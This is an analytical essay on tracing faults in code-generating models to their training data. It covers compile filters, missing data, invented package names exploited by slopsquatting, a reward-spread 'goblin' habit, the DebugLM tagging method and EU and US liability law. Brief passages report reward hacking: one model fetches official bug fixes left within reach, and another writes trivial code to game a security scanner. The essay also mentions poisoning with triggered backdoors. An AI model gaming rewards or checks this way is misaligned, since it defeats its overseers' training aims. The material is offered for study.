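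The first filter ran Python 3.10's built-in compiler on about 41 million files from The Stack v2 and discarded the 9.7% that failed to compile. A model trained on the filtered files scored higher on HumanEval and on a stricter version of it than a model trained on the unfiltered files. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the second was trained on other code in place of the discarded files. The experiment measures the effect of replacing files that don't compile with files that do, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

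The filter would discard more than broken files. It would also remove much Python 2 code, which no longer compiles because the `print` statement has changed. It would keep the weather script that imports `urllib2`, because compiling a file checks its syntax without looking for the modules it imports. Fujii and colleagues can conclude that the discarded files as a group lowered the scores, but not whether the broken code or the old code was responsible.

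Rewriting the remaining files helped far more than filtering them again. A second filter, based on a style checker, added a little over one point. Having a larger model rewrite the code in a consistent style added 7 to 9 points, and a further rewrite that made each file self-contained and more efficient added another 5 or 6. These gains don't measure how much harm the original flaws did, because the rewritten code also includes whatever the larger model contributed. Automatic renaming lowered the score on another benchmark, MBPP, by about ten points, according to He and colleagues, who recommend checking that a rewrite preserves the names other programs rely on.

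### Twelve links and the evidence for them

He and colleagues collected twelve families of links, and the evidence for them ranges from controlled experiments to guesses. The table separates studies that changed the training data from those that only observed a pattern or proposed an explanation.

| Training data | Generated code | Papers | Changed the data | Correlation or conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
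| Incorrect or obsolete code | Incorrect code | 14 | Removed code that fails to parse or compile | The same outdated calls appear in public code and in completions |
| Vulnerable code | Insecure code | 10 | Planted malicious circuit designs with a trigger | Copilot repeats vulnerable patterns more often than fixed ones |
| Protected, private or harmful content | Copied, revealing or harmful output | 6 | None described | Models output apparent passwords and licensed code |
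| Weak error handling | Fragile programs, poor tests | 2 | Removed empty error handlers, among other changes | Learned habits of checking input, as a proposed explanation |
| Poor structure | Code that is hard to change | 1 | None described | Uncurated public code, as a proposed explanation |
| Unclear code | Code that is hard to read | 2 | Fine-tuned on simplified programs | A review links tidier code with readability |
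| Slow code | Slow code | 4 | Trained on pairs of fast and slow solutions | Rarity of the best solutions, as a proposed explanation |
| Unbalanced mixture | Uneven quality | 17 | Varied the proportions | Models do better with popular libraries |
| Duplicates | Wrong imitation, repetition | 3 | Trained on a selected subset, which also changed quality | Repetitive output goes with clones in the corpus |
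| Missing topics | Errors on those topics | 22 | Fine-tuned on examples of a particular library | Models do worse with recent changes |
| Leaked test problems | Inflated scores, ignored instructions | 3 | Leaked problems on purpose | Models do worse on newer or disguised problems |
| Descriptions that don't match the code | Wrong, insecure or unclear code | 11 | Removed irrelevant pairs of methods and tests | Some studies changed several things at once |

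Ten of the twelve families include at least one study that changed the training data. Some of these studies also changed other things, so they are stronger evidence for a general link between data and failures than for the particular cause. The number of papers in a family is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. One family has only three papers, but it includes a study in which researchers deliberately leaked test problems into the training data. The model still solved the tasks afterward, but it followed an instruction to add comments only 2.4% of the time, down from 47%.

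Explanations that no experiment has tested may still be right. In tests of efficiency, programs from the best open model took on average 2.59 times as long to run as the reference solutions, and the researchers suggested that optimal solutions are rare in training data. That could explain the slow code, but so could a training objective that doesn't measure speed, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

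In several families of failures, the suspected cause is a property that no single file has, such as the mix of examples. In work by He and colleagues, the fine-tuning data for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, combined examples that used one library function with examples that used several. As the share of single-function examples rose, performance improved and then declined, peaking at a ratio of eight to two. The same example could therefore help in one mixture and do harm in another.

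### Code that the corpus lacks

The largest family, with 22 papers, concerns missing data. He et al. treat it separately from obsolete code, although both can lead to the same outdated call. The developer can remove some old examples if a model has learned too many of them, but someone has to add examples of the replacement if the model has seen none.

Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo²*, tested how well ten models handle changes to the programming language Rust, which has a new version about every six weeks. They collected 588 changes to library functions and had a language model write a programming task for each. Each task came with tests that distinguish the old usage from the new. The models solved an average of 56.1% of the tasks when the change came before their training cutoff and 32.5% when it came after.

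One period may have had more of the harder tasks, which would explain part of this difference. Models solved 65.8% of the tasks about newly approved functions, but only 38.0% of those about functions whose behavior changed but whose names did not.

Liang and colleagues also used a search tool to add relevant documentation to the prompt, which improved success on the later changes by 13.5% on average. The documentation closed more than half of the gap if that figure is in percentage points, or about a fifth if it is a relative improvement. In either case, supplying what the training data lacked eliminated some of the failures, which is better evidence that missing data caused them than the difference in dates is.

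A model may not learn a software change even if it was released before the training cutoff. Rust 1.77.0, released in March 2024, introduced a safe way to take the first few elements of a list as a fixed-size block. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, still wrote an older version with unsafe memory operations, but it used the new function correctly when told about it. Liang and colleagues blame programmers who keep to old habits and the larger number of old examples. The release also came only weeks before the cutoff, so there may have been hardly any new examples to learn from.

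A code-writing model may tell the user to install a package that no public registry contains. An attacker can then register the name and fill the package with malicious code, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five frontier models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

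No training file for these packages can exist, but other files may have suggested the names. Many real packages follow naming conventions, and a model that has learned these conventions can produce a plausible name that nobody has used. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why separately trained models produce the same names. The first version of the study also counted some names by mistake. It compared the names with old package lists and treated some import names as package names, although the two can differ (programmers install `scikit-learn` but import `sklearn`). Checking the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

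*Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses a wider definition, which also counts a package name as invented if someone registered it only after the model's cutoff, even if the package exists when the user tries to install it. A study cited by He and colleagues found that invented packages were about 10% more common for recent topics. This is consistent with missing data as a cause, but the small difference suggests that recency accounts for few of the invented names.

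Attribution ranks the examples in the training corpus, so it cannot identify an example that is missing. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 files with an outdated call and none with its replacement. Those files would rank at the top, and deleting them might well stop the model from writing the old call. But the model would still have no example of the new call and might make up a different one.

The influence formula can score a file that is not in the corpus, because it estimates the effect of giving any example slightly more weight in training. But someone has to supply the file, so they must already suspect what is missing. In the hospital experiment, Koh and Liang knew which records were missing only because they had deleted them.

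Counting training examples can help when ranking them fails. When a model writes an outdated function call, He and colleagues suggest checking how many old examples the corpus has, how common the replacement is, and whether the change came after the training cutoff. If the replacement is present but rare, the developer can give it more weight in training. If it is absent, the developer can add examples or let the model look up the documentation. He and colleagues cite a test in which documentation helped with rarely used functions, but a poor search tool lowered accuracy on common ones by 39 percentage points.

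### Rewards that spread a habit

A slight bias in the reward can have a large effect over many rounds of reinforcement learning. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a certain word, and each round of training raises the odds of the word by 10%. After 30 rounds, about 15% of the answers contain it. No single answer contributes much to this increase, and each could be good in every other way.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher at the company had noticed a few odd references to goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include the words in their check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

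The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and the investigators now found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, so the prompt alone might have explained the difference. The investigators therefore took answers produced during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. As training went on, the words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

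OpenAI thinks fine-tuning then reinforced the habit. The company had reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

An investigator who looked only at the fine-tuning data would have found these examples and might have stopped there. Filtering them out would have removed one route by which the habit spread, but reinforcement learning could have produced more of them as long as the reward stayed in place. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from the training data.

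GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. When employees tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent, they immediately noticed the references to goblins, and the developers added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. The instruction changed the output but not the model's parameters. The account has no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, and it doesn't compare models trained with and without the reward. There is still a strong case that the reward caused the habit, since the habit was concentrated where the reward applied and the reward measurably favoured it. The evidence that the habit spread through fine-tuning is weaker, because finding the words in the data shows only that the model was exposed to them.

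Flawed rewards can also teach a model to get around its task. Qwen3-Coder-Next learned to fetch official bug fixes because its training environment left them within reach. Deleting the attempts in which the model copied the fix would not have solved the problem for long, because the model could have found the shortcut again in the same environment and earned the same reward. The developer has to close off the shortcut or penalise its use.

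A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. He and colleagues describe REAL, a training method that rewards code for passing tests and for having few security and maintainability problems. When the researchers removed the reward for passing tests, the model learned to write trivial programs that did nothing useful but gave a scanner few vulnerabilities to find. Adding the tests back reduced the problem. Because the researchers changed the reward and observed the result, they could identify the cause without examining any training examples.

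### Teaching a model to label its sources

Mo and colleagues propose preparing for such investigations during training. Their method, DebugLM, teaches a model to label its answer with the name of the dataset it came from.

1. The developer gives each dataset its own tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary.
2. The model trains on every example in the usual way.
3. It also trains on a second version of each example, with a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer.
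4. When a failure occurs, the developer puts the marker in front of the prompt, and the model produces an answer followed by a tag.

The total loss is L = L_standard + β L_debug, where β sets the weight of the labelled versions. Without the marker, the model answers normally.

The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3 and Qwen-3. They fine-tuned each on four datasets and then used a fifth for reinforcement learning. The datasets, none of which consisted of code, covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The table gives the average percentage of test questions for which each method identified the right dataset.

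| Method | Llama-3 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Longest shared word sequence | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Similarity of meaning | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| DebugLM | 95.9 | 95.7 |

DebugLM did well, but the separate classifier did slightly better, scoring 98%. The classifier has no information about what happened inside the model under investigation and can only learn what each dataset looks like. A high score therefore does not show that DebugLM's tags reflect the cause of an answer. The tag may only name the dataset that the question resembles.

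Mo and colleagues ran further tests to rule out superficial matching. They reworded questions about the invented authors, combining facts from different training examples, and both models still gave the right tag every time. They also made some questions multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter. DebugLM remained accurate on these, but the methods that compare text failed. This shows that the tags don't depend on the wording or length of the answer. But the questions were still about the same topics, so a model could identify the source from an author who appears in only one dataset.

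The method also worked for smaller groups, with 199 tags for individual authors and 14 for kinds of harmful content. For each question that drew on two sources, the researchers generated ten answers and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them. DebugLM succeeded more than 99% of the time. This criterion doesn't penalise wrong tags, so a developer could get several wrong sources along with the two correct ones.

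A developer can also use the tags to block a source. When the prompt contained a dataset's tag, the models refused nearly all questions from that dataset and answered nearly all others. This might be a useful emergency measure for dangerous knowledge, but it would be much less useful for a faulty database command, because the user wants a correct program and a refusal would also withhold the good code from that source.

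Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be added to a finished model without further training, and that it may not scale to millions of overlapping sources. Code would be a hard case, since forks put the same file in many repositories. Someone could also deliberately train a model to give false tags.

The choice of tags also limits the possible answers. In these experiments, only the data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had tags, so a habit from pre-training or a failure caused by missing data would presumably get the tag of whichever tagged dataset it most resembled. A tag for the reinforcement-learning data would identify the set of tasks, but not whether the tasks, the tests or the reward had caused the problem.

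Retraining without one dataset at a time would directly test whether the tags reflect causes. If they do, removing a dataset should eliminate the behaviour that carried its tag and leave other behaviour largely unchanged. With five datasets, this would take five extra training runs per model, but the main experiments do not include it.

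## What tracing can establish about responsibility

A retraining test can show which data caused a failure, but not who should answer for it. Asking who is responsible for faulty code may mean asking what caused the failure, who was at fault, or who deserves credit or compensation, and each question needs different evidence.

Suppose a volunteer publishes a small function that deletes old thumbnails from a photo folder. The function doesn't check the file name it receives, so a name containing `..` can make it delete files elsewhere on the disk. Its permissive licence lets anyone reuse the code if they keep the volunteer's name and the licence text with it. A year after the volunteer publishes a fix, a model developer collects public code for training and picks up the old version from an abandoned copy of the project. The model reproduces the function for a company that sells photo-storage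 software, and the company ships it without the check or the volunteer's name. An attacker then uses a crafted file name to delete ten years of a customer's family photographs.

### Cause, fault and credit

All three parties helped cause this loss. The photographs would probably still exist if the volunteer had never published the function, if the developer had left out the old version, or if the company had tested what it shipped. Causation alone is therefore not enough to single out one of them.

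In a retraining test, the data to remove also depends on which of these acts the investigator is studying. If the corpus contains 200 copies of the old function, all descended from the volunteer's file, the investigator has to remove all 200 to estimate the effect of publishing that file. The retrained model might still write the same flaw without them, because leaving out the check is an easy mistake.

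Fault depends on what each party knew or could have found out, and on how hard it would have been to prevent the harm. The volunteer fixed the flaw but could not recall the copies. The developer could have looked for newer versions, as Jahanshahi and Mockus did for The Stack v2, but would have had to check hundreds of millions of files. The company had one function to test and knew that the function would be deleting customers' files. The company seems to have the weakest excuse, although it is the furthest from the training data.

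Credit depends on how much of the volunteer's code the company shipped and on the terms of the licence. The volunteer might deserve credit even for the function that destroyed the photographs. If the model had learned only to omit the check and had written a different function, the volunteer's file would be one of the causes, but there would be no copy to credit. Gurioli and colleagues similarly note that their search identifies candidate sources but does not establish that the model memorised them, and that whether reuse amounts to plagiarism depends on attribution, licensing and context as well as similarity.

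The table shows what different kinds of evidence would prove about each party.

| Evidence | Volunteer | Model developer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old file was in the corpus | Someone collected their code | It trained on the flawed version | Nothing |
| The shipped function closely matches the file | They may deserve credit | Its model may have reproduced the file | It may have shipped a copy without the required notice |
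| Retraining without any of the copies makes the flaw rarer | Their code contributed to the flaw | It could have reduced the flaw by filtering | Nothing |
| The version history dates the fix | They corrected the flaw | Whether a fix existed when it collected the code | Whether a fix existed when it shipped the product |
| The company kept its prompts and test results | Nothing | Whether its model wrote the function | Whether anyone looked for the flaw |

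The company's own records, which are easy to overlook, could help show whether the model produced the function. One of the company's programmers could have copied it straight from the abandoned project, and a search of the training corpus would return the same match. Influence scores could replace the retraining test and require less computation, but they are too unreliable to settle a dispute by themselves.

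### Liability for defective software

In the European Union, the customer's claim would fall under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026.

The new directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. The customer has to prove that the photo software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove how the defect got into the software, so they can win without tracing it to training data. The directive also doesn't reduce the company's liability to the customer when a third party, such as the attacker, contributed to the damage.

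Some of the worst software failures fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. The loss of the family photographs is covered, unless the customer can restore them from a backup for free. If the attacker had only viewed the photographs, the customer would have to rely on other law. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and exclude privacy infringements and purely economic losses. A business that lost its customer database could not claim under the directive, though it might under national law or its contract.

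Several rules make it easier for a claimant to prove a case.

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider the protection of trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
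- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to rely on the last rule. The customer in the example may not need these rules, since an expert could send the crafted file name to the software and watch it delete the files.

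The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The volunteer would therefore not be liable under it, even if tracing proved that the volunteer's file caused the flaw. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

The model developer's position is less clear. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If the photo software called the model while running, the model could be a component of the product, and its developer could be liable alongside the company for a defect in the model. But the company used the model only to write the function, so the product contains the model's output, not the model. The recitals also state that "the mere source code of software" is information and not a product. The customer could argue that the model was itself a defective product,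 but a court would then have to decide what level of safety people are entitled to expect from generated code.

Evidence about training would matter in that argument, and could also matter if the company compensated the customer and then tried to recover money from the developer. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A published fix that predates the training run would make this hard to prove.

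A customer who sues only a company that rents access to a model might still be unable to obtain that evidence. The European Union's directive requires disclosure only of evidence at the defendant's disposal, and such a company does not have the model's training corpus. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The fine for non-compliance can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

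The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what providers have to disclose. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It names large public datasets and describes other sources in general terms. For material the provider scraped from the web, it lists the domains that make up the top 10% by amount of content. Small and medium-sized providers can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. Providers report the amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges for each type of content, and they do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works.

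For the photo function, the summary might show only that the developer had scraped github.com, an entry that could cover hundreds of millions of files. To trace the flaw, an investigator needs to know the repository, file path and commit, whether the file survived filtering, and how many copies remained. The summary also includes collection dates, which could show that the developer gathered its data after the fix appeared, but not that it picked up the flawed version.

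The summary would be much more useful if the developer had trained on The Stack v2 and named it, because anyone can look up individual files there. Required disclosures are therefore most informative about data that are already public. The provider has to name a private dataset only if its existence is publicly known.

The European Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it doesn't suit debugging. Even for that purpose, it lacks detail. If a domain isn't on the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped it, but this is voluntary. The AI Office, which supervises compliance, does not check whether a model was trained on a specific work.

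Compliance started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an extensive search had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. They searched more than six months before enforcement began, so the number may have risen considerably since.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also works at the level of datasets. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The law does not require a list of files, so an investigator would face much the same limits as in Europe.

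### *Doe v. GitHub*

In the best-known lawsuit over generated code, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the coding tools Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduce their open-source code without the names, copyright notices and licence terms that came with it. They relied on a section of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids intentionally removing or altering such information.

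On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk that the tools would reproduce their code, which was enough for them to bring the claim. The complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" copies. But the judges held that the tools create new works that never contained the missing information, so there was nothing to remove.

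The lower court had dismissed the claim because the output was not identical to the originals. The appeals court did not require literal identity because, as National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing* explains, that would let a defendant evade the law by changing a word. Instead, the court asked whether someone had taken an existing copy and removed the copyright management information from it. The programmers had described Copilot as predicting likely code from statistical patterns. The result might have been different for a search engine that displayed stored files without their notices.

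The case therefore depended on how the system produces its output, and a close resemblance was not enough. The judges relied on the complaint's description of that process, which nobody had yet tested against evidence from the models. A model that had memorised a long, distinctive file could reproduce it exactly while still predicting one token at a time. It is unclear whether proof of such memorisation would change the result, because the model would still not store the file as a search engine does.

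In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling because it did not turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. The potential liability was large, since the DMCA allows damages of up to $25,000 per violation and a widely used tool could produce many violations. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* contrasts this with ordinary copyright claims, for which it gives a statutory damages limit of $30,000 per work.

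The appeals court did not rule on whether the output infringes copyright. It also declined to consider whether the defendants broke the law by stripping notices from code before training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument in the lower court. Two claims for breach of contract are still pending in that court.

After this ruling, the volunteer would probably lose a DMCA claim based only on the missing notice, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Attribution evidence would help more with a copyright claim. US courts can infer copying if the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar, and an exposure record can help show access while a resemblance search can help show similarity. The volunteer would still have to show that the function contained enough original expression for copyright to protect it, which is doubtful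 for a few routine lines.

### Access to closed corpora

Outsiders cannot get most of this evidence, since only two of the 50 leading models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues looked up in October 2025 had open training data. For the rest, outsiders have only unreliable membership tests and what the developer chooses to report. OpenAI's account of the goblins, for example, is detailed and plausible, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search of its fine-tuning data.

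The best argument for disclosure is that tracing depends on the developer, who holds the evidence and also has an interest in the result. Gurioli and colleagues argue that transparency about training corpora is necessary for tracking provenance and complying with licences. Hohensinner and colleagues add that investigators can trace flaws through a model only if both its parameters and its sources are open, and that provenance records would help to show whether a fault came from the data, the architecture or the training procedure.

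Hohensinner and colleagues attribute the secrecy to economic and proprietary concerns. The choice and mixture of data may well be among a developer's most valuable secrets, since competitors could copy them without repeating the experiments behind them. This is a good reason not to publish the full details, but a much weaker reason to refuse to answer a court's or an auditor's question about one file.

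Privacy is a more serious obstacle to publishing a corpus. Public code contains email addresses, passwords and access keys that people uploaded by mistake, and a new release would spread them further, even if their owners had deleted the originals. Fine-tuning data may include users' conversations. A list of repositories and commits avoids republishing the contents but can still point readers to exposed secrets.

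Disclosure could also help attackers, because someone who knows which repositories a developer collects and which filters it applies can plant poisoned examples more precisely. Hiding the list of repositories offers limited protection, since attackers can already guess that it includes popular public ones. Keeping the filters confidential probably matters more.

Developers might also withhold a complete list of training files because it would identify potential claimants and expose them to lawsuits. That is hardly a reason for the public to accept the secrecy, since the claims might be justified. But the most open developers are the easiest to sue, which discourages disclosure. A disclosure rule that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage.

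Developers could address some of these concerns by answering questions about the corpus without releasing it. With a Bloom filter, which takes up only 90 GB for The Stack v2, the volunteer could learn whether the developer had probably collected the old function, but not from which repository or when. However, anyone who can guess a secret could also use the filter to test whether it was in the corpus.

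An auditor with access to the corpus could find out more by searching for every copy of the function and comparing the collection date with the date of the fix, and could report the result without revealing anything else. The European Union's recitals already provide for similar arrangements in court, including redacted documents, restricted hearings, and new documents that the defendant compiles from existing evidence. A judge could presumably order a defendant developer to search for one function and report what it finds. A retraining test would cost far more and might not be proportionate in a dispute over one customer's photographs. The auditor would need to be independent, which is difficult if the developer chooses and pays them.

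Audits are of little use if the records no longer exist. At a minimum, the developer would have to keep the repository, commit, licence and collection date of each file, the filters it passed, and the training runs that used it. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to keep the tasks, tests and rewards. It could publish a hash of all these records when it releases the model. If anyone later altered an entry, the records would no longer match the hash, but an auditor could not use the hash to detect a file that the developer had left out from the start.

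For the photo function, such a record would show whether the developer trained on the flawed version after the fix had appeared, with no need for influence scores or retraining. It would still take judgement to decide whether the developer should have noticed the fix.
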